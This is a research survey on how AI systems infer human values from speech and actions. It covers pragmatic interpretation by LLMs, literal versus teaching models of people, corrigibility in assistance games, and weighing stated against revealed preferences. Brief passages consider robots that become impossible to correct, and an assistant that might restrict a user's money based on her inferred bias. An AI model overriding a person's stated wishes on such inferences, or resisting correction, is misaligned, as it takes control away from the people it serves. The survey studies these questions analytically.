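Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. They compared 25 models with 313 people on sentences containing "if," in four languages. Such sentences are common in requests. When Dana says "If the flight is under $300, book it," most people will infer that she doesn't want a more expensive one. But when she says "If you're booking my trip, I like aisle seats," she likes aisle seats no matter who books.

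In the experiment, people drew the first kind of inference in more than 88 percent of cases and the second in 57 percent. Most models applied one rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, followed textbook logic, under which the sentence implies nothing about what happens when the condition is false. Eight others treated every "if" as "only if." Meta's Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer for 97 percent of sentences like Dana's first and 17 percent of those like her second.

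Models got no credit when they drew no conclusion, although a flight assistant in doubt about a $310 fare probably should check with Dana. For sentences of the second kind, even people gave the expected answer only a little more than half the time. Still, applying one rule to every sentence is a weakness in a listener. Morosi and colleagues ran the models in October and November 2025, so newer models may do better.

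Test design probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. *AwarenessBench* (2026), for instance, leaves out any question that three earlier models all answered correctly. This keeps the test difficult, so a low score does not show that a model would misunderstand everyday requests.

Tests of listening also do not show whether a language model would make a good speaker model. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) compared 14 models as speakers and as judges. Many were better at judging whether a response was appropriate than at producing an appropriate one, and getting an item right as a judge often did not predict getting it right as a speaker. On one set of questions with false assumptions, for example, Mistral-7B rejected the assumption only 2 percent of the time, but it was right more than 30 percent of the time when judging whether an answer had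 rejected it. On a word-choice task, by contrast, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always produced the right word but were less accurate as judges. A system like CLIPS relies on the language model to predict what a person would say, so its designers need to test that ability directly.

### Who supplied the values

In all the experiments with human speakers, the researchers decided what the speakers would communicate. Mushroom guides had to pass a quiz on the values before they started and could look them up at any time. FlightPref players were told to pretend that "fake" preferences were their own. Teachers in the shape game could see what every shape was worth, and players in the party game knew the number they had to convey.

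Because researchers wrote the reward function themselves, they can tell whether one listener recovered more of it than another. If they didn't know the reward function, they could only compare one interpretation of the speaker with another.

But the experimental design also builds in what a learner of values most needs to establish, which is that speakers know their preferences and report them sincerely. The speakers knew the reward function perfectly, so they couldn't sincerely misreport it the way Dana does when she says that she doesn't care about money and then lies awake over her balance. They also had reason to be sincere. Shape teachers and flight customers earned more when their partners did well, and mushroom guides were asked to be helpful and had nothing to gain from misleading a tourist. Dana may have a reason to misstate her preferences, since she may want her adviser to think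 well of her.

Because researchers assign the values in these experiments, they can also determine the sign of β, which no conversation can reveal. If a listener assumed that every mushroom guide was a saboteur, it would send tourists to the worst mushrooms, and the researchers would see the mistake because they know which mushrooms are good. If a learner made the same assumption about Dana, there would be no known values to check its conclusions against.

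The learners were also given the form of the reward function. A mushroom's value depended only on its color and texture, and a flight's on eight listed features. Lin and colleagues' model initially treated all combinations of tastes as equally likely, which was correct because the researchers had drawn them at random. But Dana's reasons for saving might include a sick parent or a quarrel with her sister, and a learner that omitted these could fit her words well and still be wrong about what she values.

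Lin and colleagues suggest studying how people communicate their real preferences. Researchers could, for example, ask travelers to describe what they like and then see which flights they book. The bookings would show the travelers' real preferences only if travelers generally book what they like. That assumption is probably safe for flights, but not for Dana's savings.

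## The case for assuming less about speakers' intentions

A learner that draws conclusions from a speaker's choice of words can be misled if the speaker did not choose them with the learner in mind. Suppose Dana asks for a window seat and does not mention the airline. A learner that expects her to tell it everything important will conclude that she doesn't care which airline she flies, when she may only have been thinking about the view. A learner that expects less will miss some of what she conveys when she is trying to inform it. Milli and Dragan (2019) compare these two mistakes in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* and argue that it is safer to assume that people are not trying to teach the learner.

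### Learners that expect teaching

Milli and Dragan were responding to earlier work that favored assuming more about people's intentions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats value learning as a game in which a person and a robot earn the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it. In the paper's example, the person makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

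Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore has a reason to teach the robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect people to do so.

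In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) had a robot assume that a person was trying to teach it what she wanted. In one simulated kitchen, a cook wants soup but the robot expects salad. When she waits instead of adding spinach, the robot infers that she wants soup, because a cook who wanted salad would have added it. With four possible recipes, the pair made the right meal 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when the cook acted as if she were alone and the robot expected her to. The robot's assumption about the cook was correct in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when that assumption is wrong.

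### Grass and pavement

To illustrate the problem, Milli and Dragan describe a robot that may walk on pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on grass. It watches a person cross a park. If the grass is off limits, she takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a person who just wants to get across is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

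Suppose the robot initially thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, then sees her take the pavement. If it expects no teaching, the probability that the grass is off limits rises to 1/(1 + 1/2), or 67 percent. If it expects teaching, the probability rises to 100 percent. A robot that is wrong about whether she is teaching will be too sure that the grass is off limits if she was simply crossing the park, and not sure enough if she was teaching.

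The costs of these errors depend on what the robot does next. Say it can gain 3 points by crossing permitted grass, lose 1 by crossing forbidden grass, or stay on the pavement for 0. After seeing the person take the pavement, the robot that expects no teaching still crosses the grass, because a one-third chance of gaining 3 outweighs a two-thirds chance of losing 1. The robot that expects teaching stays off. Their average scores are:

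| | Person teaches | Person does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| Robot expects no teaching | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Milli and Dragan call the person who is simply crossing the park "literal" and the teacher "pedagogic." In their usage, a literal person pursues her goal without trying to inform anyone, and a literal robot expects her to act this way. Such a robot still reasons about why she acted as she did, whereas the literal listener in a rational speech act model considers only what words mean.

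### The ranking and its proof

Milli and Dragan's theorem covers any common-payoff game, meaning any game in which both players receive the same payoff. Write U(H, R) for that payoff when the person follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. The payoff can be the reward they earn together or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Two definitions do most of the work:

- A **best response** is the robot policy that does best against a given human policy: U(H, BR(H)) ≥ U(H, R) for every R.
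- An **improving response** is a human policy that does at least as well against the current robot as her previous policy did: U(IR(R₀), R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).

Let H₀ be the person who does not teach and R₀ the best response to her. Let H₁ be the person who teaches R₀, which requires only an improving response, and let R₁ be the best response to H₁. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

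The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ is an improving response to R₀.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

Wrongly assuming that a person is teaching never turns out better than wrongly assuming that she isn't. The paper's claim that it always turns out worse is too strong, because the inequalities allow ties. The theorem holds even if the person teaches badly, as long as her teaching does no harm.

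The result supports expecting no teaching only in that R₀ has the better worst case. In the park, its worst average is 1.00, against 0.75 for R₁, the robot that expects teaching. But a designer who cares about average performance also needs to know how many people teach. With these payoffs, expecting teaching is better on average whenever more than a third of people teach. By the theorem, R₁ does at least as well as R₀ with people who teach as the model predicts, so Milli and Dragan's broader case depends on whether real people teach that way.

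### What people did when asked to teach

To find out, Milli and Dragan used data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016). Sixty participants moved across a grid toward a goal, and two were excluded because of missing data. Each of three tile colors (orange, purple and cyan) could be safe or take away 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colors were safe. Some earned a bonus only for their own route. Others also earned points for how well a second person would cross a different grid after watching their route.

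The people who were teaching visited a wider variety of safe colors and revisited tiles more often, 1.38 times on average compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard algorithm that was not designed to learn from teaching learned the tile values better from their routes than from the others' routes.

Milli and Dragan had two simulated robots guess the reward function from the routes. The pairings ranked as follows, from most to least accurate:

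1. The robot expected no teaching, but the person was teaching.
2. The robot expected teaching, and the person was teaching.
3. The robot expected no teaching, and the person was not teaching.
4. The robot expected teaching, but the person was not teaching.

The first pairing was significantly more accurate than the last, as the theorem predicts for the two kinds of mistake. The theorem also predicts that the second pairing should do at least as well as the first, but it did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant. The robot that expected no teaching therefore did at least as well as the one that expected it, even with people who had been asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the robot that expected teaching did better, so the problem was how real people taught.

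Part of the explanation is that people varied. The teaching model fit better for only 70.0 percent of the people in the teaching condition, while the non-teaching model fit better for 89.7 percent of those in the other condition. The accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, when the simulated teachers followed the teaching model only 70 percent of the time. It also fell to 90 percent when each simulated person mixed the two styles in proportions estimated from a real participant. The other robot's accuracy hardly changed.

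Variation cannot be the whole explanation, because at 90 percent the robot that expected teaching would still have been more accurate. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in ways they had not identified, and that expecting no teaching was more robust to these "unknown unknowns." This evidence comes from one teaching model on one small grid, and a better model might have done better.

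### Predicting behavior and inferring values

A more accurate model of how people teach does not always fix this problem. Milli and Dragan gave the robot a mixture of the two models. The mixture predicted the teachers' routes much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward function did not improve. They also constructed a small example in which the model that predicts behavior better is worse at inferring values.

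This example replaces the original's abstract symbols with remarks about money. Three people want to save and six want to spend. Each person makes one remark, and two models assign a probability to each remark.

| Remark | Savers who said it | Spenders who said it | Model A: saver, spender | Model B: saver, spender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I must cut back." | 2 | 0 | 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 |
| "Money's tight." | 1 | 2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
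| "I deserve a treat." | 0 | 4 | 0, 2/3 | 0, 1/3 |

Model A gives the nine remarks a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times the (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ that Model B gives them. Now suppose a learner uses each model to infer who wants what, starting from even odds. Both models identify the speakers of the first and last remarks with certainty. After "Money's tight," Model A leaves the odds even, while Model B gives a two-thirds chance that the speaker wants to spend, which is right for two of the three people who said it. The probability of getting all nine people right is (1/2)³, or 12.5 percent, with Model A and (1/3) × (2/3)², or 14.8 percent, with Model B. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, a slip that would reverse the result.)

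Model A matches the counts perfectly but loses because the learner starts from even odds when two thirds of the people are spenders. With the right starting odds, Model A would reach 14.8 percent and Model B would fall to 12.8. Model B wins only because its error about what spenders say happens to offset the learner's error about how common they are. Real learners probably make several errors at once, so correcting one can make their conclusions worse.

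Other work suggests that this is not the usual outcome. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward, but the proof uses a person who deviates from the model at exactly the actions the learner observes. The paper also shows that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most 2/c times the model's error, measured by how far the model's predictions diverge from the person's behavior. The constant c reflects how sharply that behavior distinguishes one reward from another.

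They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The learner's estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily as its model of them moved from near-perfect play toward how they actually played.

The smoothness condition roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as a value increases, it never becomes more attractive again. Speech can violate this, since people say "Great" about things they love and, sarcastically, about things they hate. The bound also assumes that only one reward function fits the data, so it does not cover the sign flip.

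The kind of error matters as well as its size. Skalse and Abate show that a learner using the standard model of noisy choice can misjudge how noisy a person is and still rank courses of action correctly. Mistaking the kind of decision-maker is more serious. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality impaired inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one of its examples, a shortsighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one farther away. A learner that assumes she can see both concludes that the nearer one must be almost as good.

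A wrong model can reverse a conclusion. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a set of preferences among four answers that no single scoring of the answers could produce. The preferences on balance favor one pair of answers, but a standard method that assumes such a scoring exists gives that pair the lower average reward.

### When expecting no teaching is the riskier choice

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a robot that expects no teaching can be impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to one of two shapes. At one point, the shape she wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows the next block at the side or on top. If the robot initially gives her shape probability b, then after she places a block at the side its belief rises only to

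2b / (1 + b).

This is below one half whenever b is below one third. In that case the robot builds the wrong shape whatever she does, even if it assumes she acts perfectly. A robot that expects her to teach can take the same block as a deliberate signal and revise its guess.

The same formula applies in the park. If the robot starts out 80 percent sure that the grass is fine to walk on, seeing one person keep to the pavement lowers its confidence to 67 percent, and it may well walk on forbidden grass. If she kept to the pavement on two later walks, its confidence would fall to 33 percent. But she doesn't get that chance if the robot acts after one demonstration, as it does with the blocks.

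Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot that expects people to be teaching it responds more to their cues, even if its model of them is inaccurate. This helps when someone is trying to correct the robot, but it also makes the robot overreact when someone takes the pavement for no particular reason. Whether overreacting is a greater risk than missing a correction depends on how confident the robot was beforehand and how easily it can undo a mistake.

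### From routes to remarks

A policy can include remarks as well as movements, so the theorem applies to speech as long as speaker and listener share a payoff. It does not cover deceptive speakers or others whose interests differ from the listener's. If Dana wants her adviser to think she is prudent, she may gain from a remark that makes his advice worse, so the theorem no longer guarantees the ranking.

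The grid data transfer less easily to speech. People on the grid could ignore the observer and still have a sensible route to take, but it is harder to say what Dana would tell her assistant if she were not trying to communicate anything. Muttering over a bank statement may be an example, but a request is not. Teaching also takes less effort in speech, since Dana only has to add a few words, while a teacher on the grid has to make detours. People may therefore teach more readily when they talk, which would make it safer to expect teaching than it was on the grid.

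A learner often overhears remarks meant for somebody else. When Dana tells a friend about her finances, she leaves out whatever the friend already knows. Even if a learner reading the conversation later correctly assumes that she was trying to inform someone, it would be wrong to treat her omissions as signs of what she doesn't care about.

People also depart from models in unexpected ways when they speak. The mushroom guides, for example, told the truth where the speaker model predicted helpful exaggeration. A learner can therefore go wrong by assuming too much about how speakers try to help, even when they clearly mean to.

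Human listeners seem to adjust their inferences to the speaker. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews experiments in which people hear a phrase such as "the tall cup." They normally take "tall" as a sign that there is also a short cup, and so find the right object sooner. They stopped drawing this inference when experimenters told them the speaker had an impairment that affects language and they also heard the speaker mislabel objects and give redundant descriptions. In another experiment, people judged that uninformative sentences, such as "some people have noses with two nostrils," made more sense when they believed the sentences came from a non-native speaker.

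### Inferring the intention instead of assuming it

Sumers and colleagues acted on Milli and Dragan's warning in their study of advice to mushroom pickers. Their learner infers the speaker's horizon along with her values, to reduce the risk of assuming the wrong intention.

That learner did better than those that assumed a short or a long horizon. It even did slightly better than the one that was given the true horizon, which Sumers and colleagues take as a sign of "the inevitability of misspecification." The approach also worked better than Milli and Dragan's attempt to mix two models, perhaps because the form of a message reveals more about the speaker's intention than a route across tiles does.

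Inferring the horizon helps the learner judge how widely a remark applies, but not whether the speaker is trying to help at all. Every speaker the learner considers is cooperative, knows the true values, gives words their expected meanings and makes a single remark. Even the speaker with the shortest horizon is trying to help with the current choice. If Dana is making small talk, the learner will still look for the values that would make her remark useful.

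A designer could add other kinds of speaker to the list. In the park, a robot that assumed 70 percent of people were teaching would, after seeing someone take the pavement, put the probability that the grass was off limits at 87 percent. It would be 67 percent if the robot assumed nobody was teaching and 100 percent if it assumed everybody was. But the 70 percent estimate would need evidence. Milli and Dragan could estimate theirs because they knew which tiles were safe and which participants had been asked to teach.

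Another option is to learn the whole model of the person from data. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a Minecraft assistant with a model based on imitating human players, without specifying whether those players were teaching. The assistant significantly reduced the number of actions real players needed to build a house. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. But the researchers supplied the goals, as in the experiments on speech.

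A person and an assistant could also develop shared habits over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods for both sides to learn to coordinate through repeated interaction, where the person rarely changes her behavior and the assistant adapts to her. But the habits they develop may not be the obvious ones. Fisac and colleagues note that pressing a blue button to ask for a red object works well if both sides expect it. If Dana and her assistant settled on such a reversed code, a newcomer who heard her words without knowing the code would get her wishes backward.

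A robot that does not expect people to teach it still has this problem, because it relies on the normative assumption that people mostly do what serves their goals.

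## The case for checking words against actions

A learner that assumes people do what serves their goals will conclude from Dana's payday spending that she likes to spend, while one that assumes people report their values truthfully will conclude from her words that she wants to save. Her friends would probably consider both what she does and what she says. They would be more likely to believe her if she had once asked her bank to move money into savings on payday, and less likely if she had laughed at a colleague for doing so.

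On this view, a learner should trust a person's words more the more closely they match the person's actions. But the learner can treat those actions as evidence against the words only if it already assumes something about how the person's actions relate to their values.

### Trying to get the sword

In Armstrong's example of the sword and the iPhone, the recipient could choose only what to say about her gift. *Normative assumptions* extends the example so that she can also raise or lower her chances of getting the sword. Suppose she gets the sword and says she is happy with it. If her remark is accurate, she wanted the sword. Trying to get it would then show that she is good at pursuing what she wants, while trying to avoid it would show that she worked against herself.

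Acting and speaking are separate decisions, so she could be competent at one and bad at the other. But a planner that works one way for actions and the opposite way for speech takes longer to describe than one that works the same way for both, so a preference for simple explanations favors the planner that is rational in both. Repeating the experiment with other gifts strengthens the case, because an explanation on which she is competent only about swords needs another exception each time her words and actions agree about something else.

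Agreement between her words and actions would not be enough without also assuming that her remarks are accurate. A mirror speaker who fails at everything she attempts would show the same agreement and is almost as simple to describe.

### Five paydays and one statement

Armstrong's planners are either perfectly rational or perfectly anti-rational, but the same reasoning can be applied to less consistent people by using probabilities. Suppose Dana spends her $200 on four paydays out of five and says she wants to save. The learner's hypotheses are that she values saving or that she values spending, combined with one of two planners. On each payday, one planner follows her values with probability 0.8, and the other opposes them with probability 0.8. Her report about her values is accurate with probability 0.9.

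If she values spending and follows her values, the probability of her record is proportional to 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 0.0819. It is the same if she values saving and works against it. Under the other two combinations it is proportional to 0.2⁴ × 0.8, or 0.0013, which is 64 times smaller. Her statement then multiplies the probability of each explanation by 0.9 if she values saving on it and by 0.1 if she values spending. Starting with all four equally likely, and rescaling so that they add up to 100 percent, the learner gets:

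| Dana values | Her planner | At the start | After five paydays | After her statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving | Follows her values | 25% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Saving | Opposes her values | 25% | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| Spending | Follows her values | 25% | 49.2% | 9.8% |
| Spending | Opposes her values | 25% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Based on her actions alone, there is a 50 percent chance that she values saving. Her statement raises it to 90 percent. It also makes it 89 percent likely that her planner works against her values. She said nothing about that, but her past actions already implied that if she values saving, she is probably going wrong on payday. An assistant can therefore infer her values from what she says, and then her bias from what she does. It needs both conclusions, because it should lock her money away only if she wants to save and tends not to.

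*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a more general limit on learning from actions. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same record of a person but require different actions. For any procedure that uses only the record, the probabilities of choosing the right action in each world add up to at most one. The procedure must therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however long the record. A declaration from the person may rule out one of the worlds, provided the learner believes it.

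Few people would start by thinking that Dana is as likely to work against her values as to follow them. If the learner begins 90 percent sure that she follows them, the chance that she values saving is 11 percent before her statement and 53 percent after it. Watching her for longer would not help much. If she went on spending on four paydays out of five for years, these figures would settle at 10 and 50 percent. More paydays can only rule out the explanations that already fit her record badly, which leaves a sensible spender and a weak-willed saver. In the long run,

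odds that she values saving = r / (1 − r) × (1 − q) / q

where r is the probability that her report is accurate and q is the initial probability that she follows her values. With both at 0.9, they cancel. An economist who sets q at 0.99 would end up with an 8 percent chance that Dana values saving. A friend who has watched many people fail to save, and sets q at 0.7, would end up with 79 percent. They have seen the same paydays and heard the same words.

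Researchers can sometimes separate values from errors using choices alone if they assume that only certain kinds of error are possible. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with language models playing repeated games, estimating what a model prefers together with factors such as how heavily it discounts the future. But if the possible errors include a fully reversed planner, which always chooses what it values least, researchers cannot use choices alone to tell that error from reversed values.

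So far the learner has taken the accuracy of Dana's reports as given. Suppose instead it thinks two possibilities are equally likely, that her reports are 90 percent accurate or that she would say "I want to save" half the time whatever she valued. It still starts out 90 percent sure that she follows her values. If she spends on four paydays, hearing her say "I want to save" lowers the chance that she is a reliable speaker from 50 to 28 percent, and the chance that she values saving is only 23 percent. If she had saved on those paydays, the same words would have raised the chance that she is reliable to 62 percent.

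A learner can therefore trust a person's words more when they match her actions, but only because it assumes she is more likely to act on her values than against them. If it assumed both were equally likely, it would estimate her reliability at 50 percent whether or not her words matched her actions.

### Combining many kinds of evidence

People reveal what they want in many ways besides statements and purchases. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe all of them in the same terms. They treat each piece of behavior as a roughly rational choice from a set of options, even if nobody presented the options to the person. To interpret it, a learner needs two things:

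- **A choice set, C,** which lists what the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running.
- **A grounding function, ψ,** which translates each option into robot behavior. Switching the robot off means that it stays where it is, while leaving it on means that it finishes what it was doing.

The probability that she picks option c is then proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), where r is her reward function and β measures how reliably she chooses well.

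For speech, the options are the things she could have said, and each one translates into the robot behaviors consistent with it. A robot that never moves technically obeys "Do not go into the water," but if she had wanted it to do nothing, she would probably have said so. Jeon and colleagues note that this reasoning is equivalent to the rational speech act model. Their approach also covers evidence nobody meant to give, such as a neat row of shoes by the door. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the approach to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions.

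To combine several pieces of evidence, the learner multiplies their probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Each piece of evidence can have its own β. For Dana, this means adding up the evidence on each side. With the reliabilities used above, each payday adds ln 4 to the side that matches what she did, and her statement adds ln 9 to the side of saving. The paydays outweigh her statement, and the chance that she values saving comes to 12 percent.

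That is far below 53 percent because a positive β makes every choice count in favor of what she chose. The learner can treat Dana's paydays as unreliable evidence, but it cannot infer that she tends to act against her values. Jeon and colleagues do allow a negative β, which describes an anti-rational person, but later work such as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) requires β to be at least zero.

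One improvement is to estimate β separately for each kind of feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating people's rationality can badly damage the inferred reward. Fitting β to data from real people improved the results even when those people had systematic biases. If the learner had evidence that Dana's payday choices matched her values only 55 percent of the time, it would assign an 83 percent chance to her valuing saving. But measuring that match rate would require some paydays for which her values were already known.

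Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once her values are known. That assumption fails when one motive distorts several of her statements. It can also fail when a person chooses which kind of feedback to give. Jeon and colleagues show this with a simulated robot that has to cross a grid without touching lava. The person could correct the robot's route or switch it off, and she tended to switch it off when every possible correction led through lava. A learner that accounted for her choice to switch it off instead of correcting it became more confident that lava was bad.

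But the same reasoning led to large errors when the simulated person picked between the two kinds of feedback at random. Similarly, Dana could have set up an automatic transfer instead of telling her assistant that she wants to save. Her choosing to talk may be evidence that she doesn't much want to save, but only if she knew about automatic transfers and thought about the choice.

### Words and choices in experiments

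Words and actions often fill in each other's gaps rather than conflict, as they did for CLIPS. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, trained a robot arm to carry a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The instruction "Stay away" does not specify what to avoid, and a demonstration of a curved path might reflect only a preference for curves. Hwang and colleagues had a language model compare the demonstration with the shortest path and complete the instruction, for example as "Stay away from the laptop." The language model then listed which measurements mattered, and training penalized the learner if its reward estimate changed when any other measurement did. The method did up to 15 percent better than earlier ones and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

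Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's choices with their written instructions as guides for an AI agent. They had 267 people choose between two lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an agent that would choose for them. One agent received only a person's choices and another only the person's instructions. On 13 new pairs, the agent with the choices matched what people chose for themselves 74 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the agent with the instructions and 65 percent for an agent with no information about the person. As few as two past choices could be as useful as the written instructions.

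People seemed to have trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the instructions from their choices, the match rose to 73 percent. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent did better than the other, only 56 percent of people had picked the better one, which is not significantly more than chance.

However, Ellis and Huang scored both agents against more choices. If someone makes the same mistake every time, an agent that copies the mistake will score better than one that does what she asked. In a similar test with Dana's paydays, the agent that ignored her words would score higher. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation, or a wish to look good, makes her words and choices differ.

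The same problem affects their most interesting result. Choices had the largest advantage among people who often showed Allais effects, in which a preference between two gambles reverses after a change that standard theory treats as irrelevant. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences may be more complicated and so harder to describe. But these people may instead have described what they wanted and then chosen badly, which would produce the same match rates.

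AI agents already have to resolve conflicts between what people say and what they do. When Ellis and Huang gave agents written instructions and a history that pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. Two people with the same instructions and history could therefore get different decisions if they used different products.

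Another approach is to ask people to correct what a model has inferred from their choices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had 899 people make 20 choices each, either between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. After each choice, some participants saw what the model had inferred about them, for example that they loved emotional depth. They could then keep or remove each inference or, in another version of the task, change its strength.

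For the dilemmas, these corrections improved predictions of other choices by 4.5 percentage points when people kept or removed inferences and by 2.3 points when they adjusted the inferences. For films, adjusting inferences improved predictions by 2.6 points, but keeping or removing them made no significant difference. Corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices. In every case, participants preferred the profiles that included their corrections, even where the corrections had not improved predictions. They may have known something about themselves that their film choices didn't show, or they may have preferred a more flattering description.

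Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use what people say to sort them into types, without assuming that it is accurate. Someone who gives herself a 90 percent chance of taking a job whatever it pays differs from someone who says 90 percent for a high wage and 10 percent for a low one, even if both exaggerate. The researchers then compare the actual decisions of people who gave the same answers but ended up in different circumstances.

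In a survey of older Americans, people's predictions implied that poor health would raise their chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Their later decisions implied a smaller effect, and an estimate combining predictions and decisions was close to the one from decisions alone.

This method requires only that the same underlying traits shape what people say and what they do. It would work even for mirror speakers, who are just as easy to sort. But this assumption is enough only because Méango and colleagues are predicting decisions. Their method would help forecast whether Dana will spend her next $200, but it wouldn't tell us whether she should.

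### Labeling lies takes more testimony

The worked example assumed that reports are 90 percent accurate. To estimate that figure, a designer could have people label lies about values. *Normative assumptions* objects that this is "just asking humans again, at a meta level." A person who can mislead others by saying "I am not racist" can also mislead them by adding that the previous statement was true. Labels from other people reflect those people's own biases. If most people overestimate how thrifty they are, labelers will probably believe Dana for the same reason she believes herself, and collecting more labels will repeat the error.

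To avoid assuming that speakers are honest, a designer could label a statement false whenever the speaker's behavior contradicts it, but this rule would count every weak-willed person as a liar. It would label Dana's "I want to save" a lie, along with every smoker's claim that he wants to quit. The learner would then learn only from the stated wants of people who already act on them, so it could never learn that someone needs help doing what they say they want.

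### The alien who trusted emotional speech

Armstrong tells a story about an alien who checks humans' words against their actions and still misunderstands them. She notices that people say different things in calm, private conversation than they do in public when they feel strongly. She decides that they mean what they say in the emotional public moments, because her own species behaves in much the same way.

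The alien finds plenty of support. People often praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but go out of their way to serve them. Their conduct fits the praise, so she dismisses the mockery as hypocrisy, perhaps a way of bonding with friends. Most humans would say that people serve the powerful because they need something from them. She misses this because she takes conduct as a guide to what people value. When someone calmly writes that strong emotions are authentic, she thinks the writer has accidentally revealed some of the truth.

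She is hard to correct because anyone who takes her aside and calmly explains is using the kind of speech she ignores. She may politely agree, since she thinks calm agreement means nothing, and people could take a long time to realize that they have not persuaded her. If they then declare in public, with great feeling, that they mean what they say in private, other people will contradict them and the performance will seem odd. She concludes that emotional speeches in praise of calm speech are insincere, which makes her mistake harder to fix. Armstrong points out that she is right about those speeches, because people staged them for her benefit.

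Some readers were not sure that she was mistaken. One said that people sometimes use emotional excitement to express things they would otherwise hold back. Another was surprised by her confidence, and would have expected an observer facing an unlearnable mind to be too uncertain to act. Armstrong answered that her confidence might be reasonable by ordinary standards, because she might predict human behavior better than humans do. She could not tell from accurate predictions that she had people's values wrong.

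Another reader would have ignored what people say and watched how they use scarce resources, such as energy. But a very intelligent alien who did this would see people ignore nearly all of the countless ways they could make money, and conclude that they don't want to be rich. To avoid that conclusion, the alien would need to know what people overlook and what they find difficult.

### Testing speakers on facts

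A more promising suggestion was to find a fact that people have a motive to lie about, then see whether they report it more accurately in public or in private. The alien could ask people in both settings how much they owe and compare their answers with their bank records. This avoids the problem with labeled lies, because a bank record doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of who is honest.

The test would show in which settings people tell the truth about debts. To apply the result to values, the alien would have to assume that people are truthful about both in the same settings, much as *Using lying to detect human values* assumes that both kinds of lying look alike. She could accept the result for debts and still insist that people reveal their values only when they are shouting. The test also cannot detect sincere mistakes about values, such as Dana's belief that she doesn't care about money.

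Even so, checking words against actions is an improvement, because the learner can observe which settings make people honest about facts instead of having to assume it. The learner then needs to assume only that values are similar to facts in this respect. One commenter added that psychologists who run such experiments already share most of their subjects' understanding of people, which helps them decide what to test and how to interpret the answers.

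### Relying on shared habits of interpretation

People rarely make the alien's mistake, although she has at least as much evidence as they do. Armstrong's explanation is that humans have similar capacities for empathy, which they apply to themselves as well as to others. Write E_H(h_K) for the preferences that observer H attributes to person K after seeing K's behavior, h_K. Then

E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

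Another observer, J, reaches roughly the same conclusion as H, and so does K, whose evidence ȟ_K also includes K's own private thoughts. When a friend tells Dana that she seems to want to save but can't resist the shops, Dana will probably agree.

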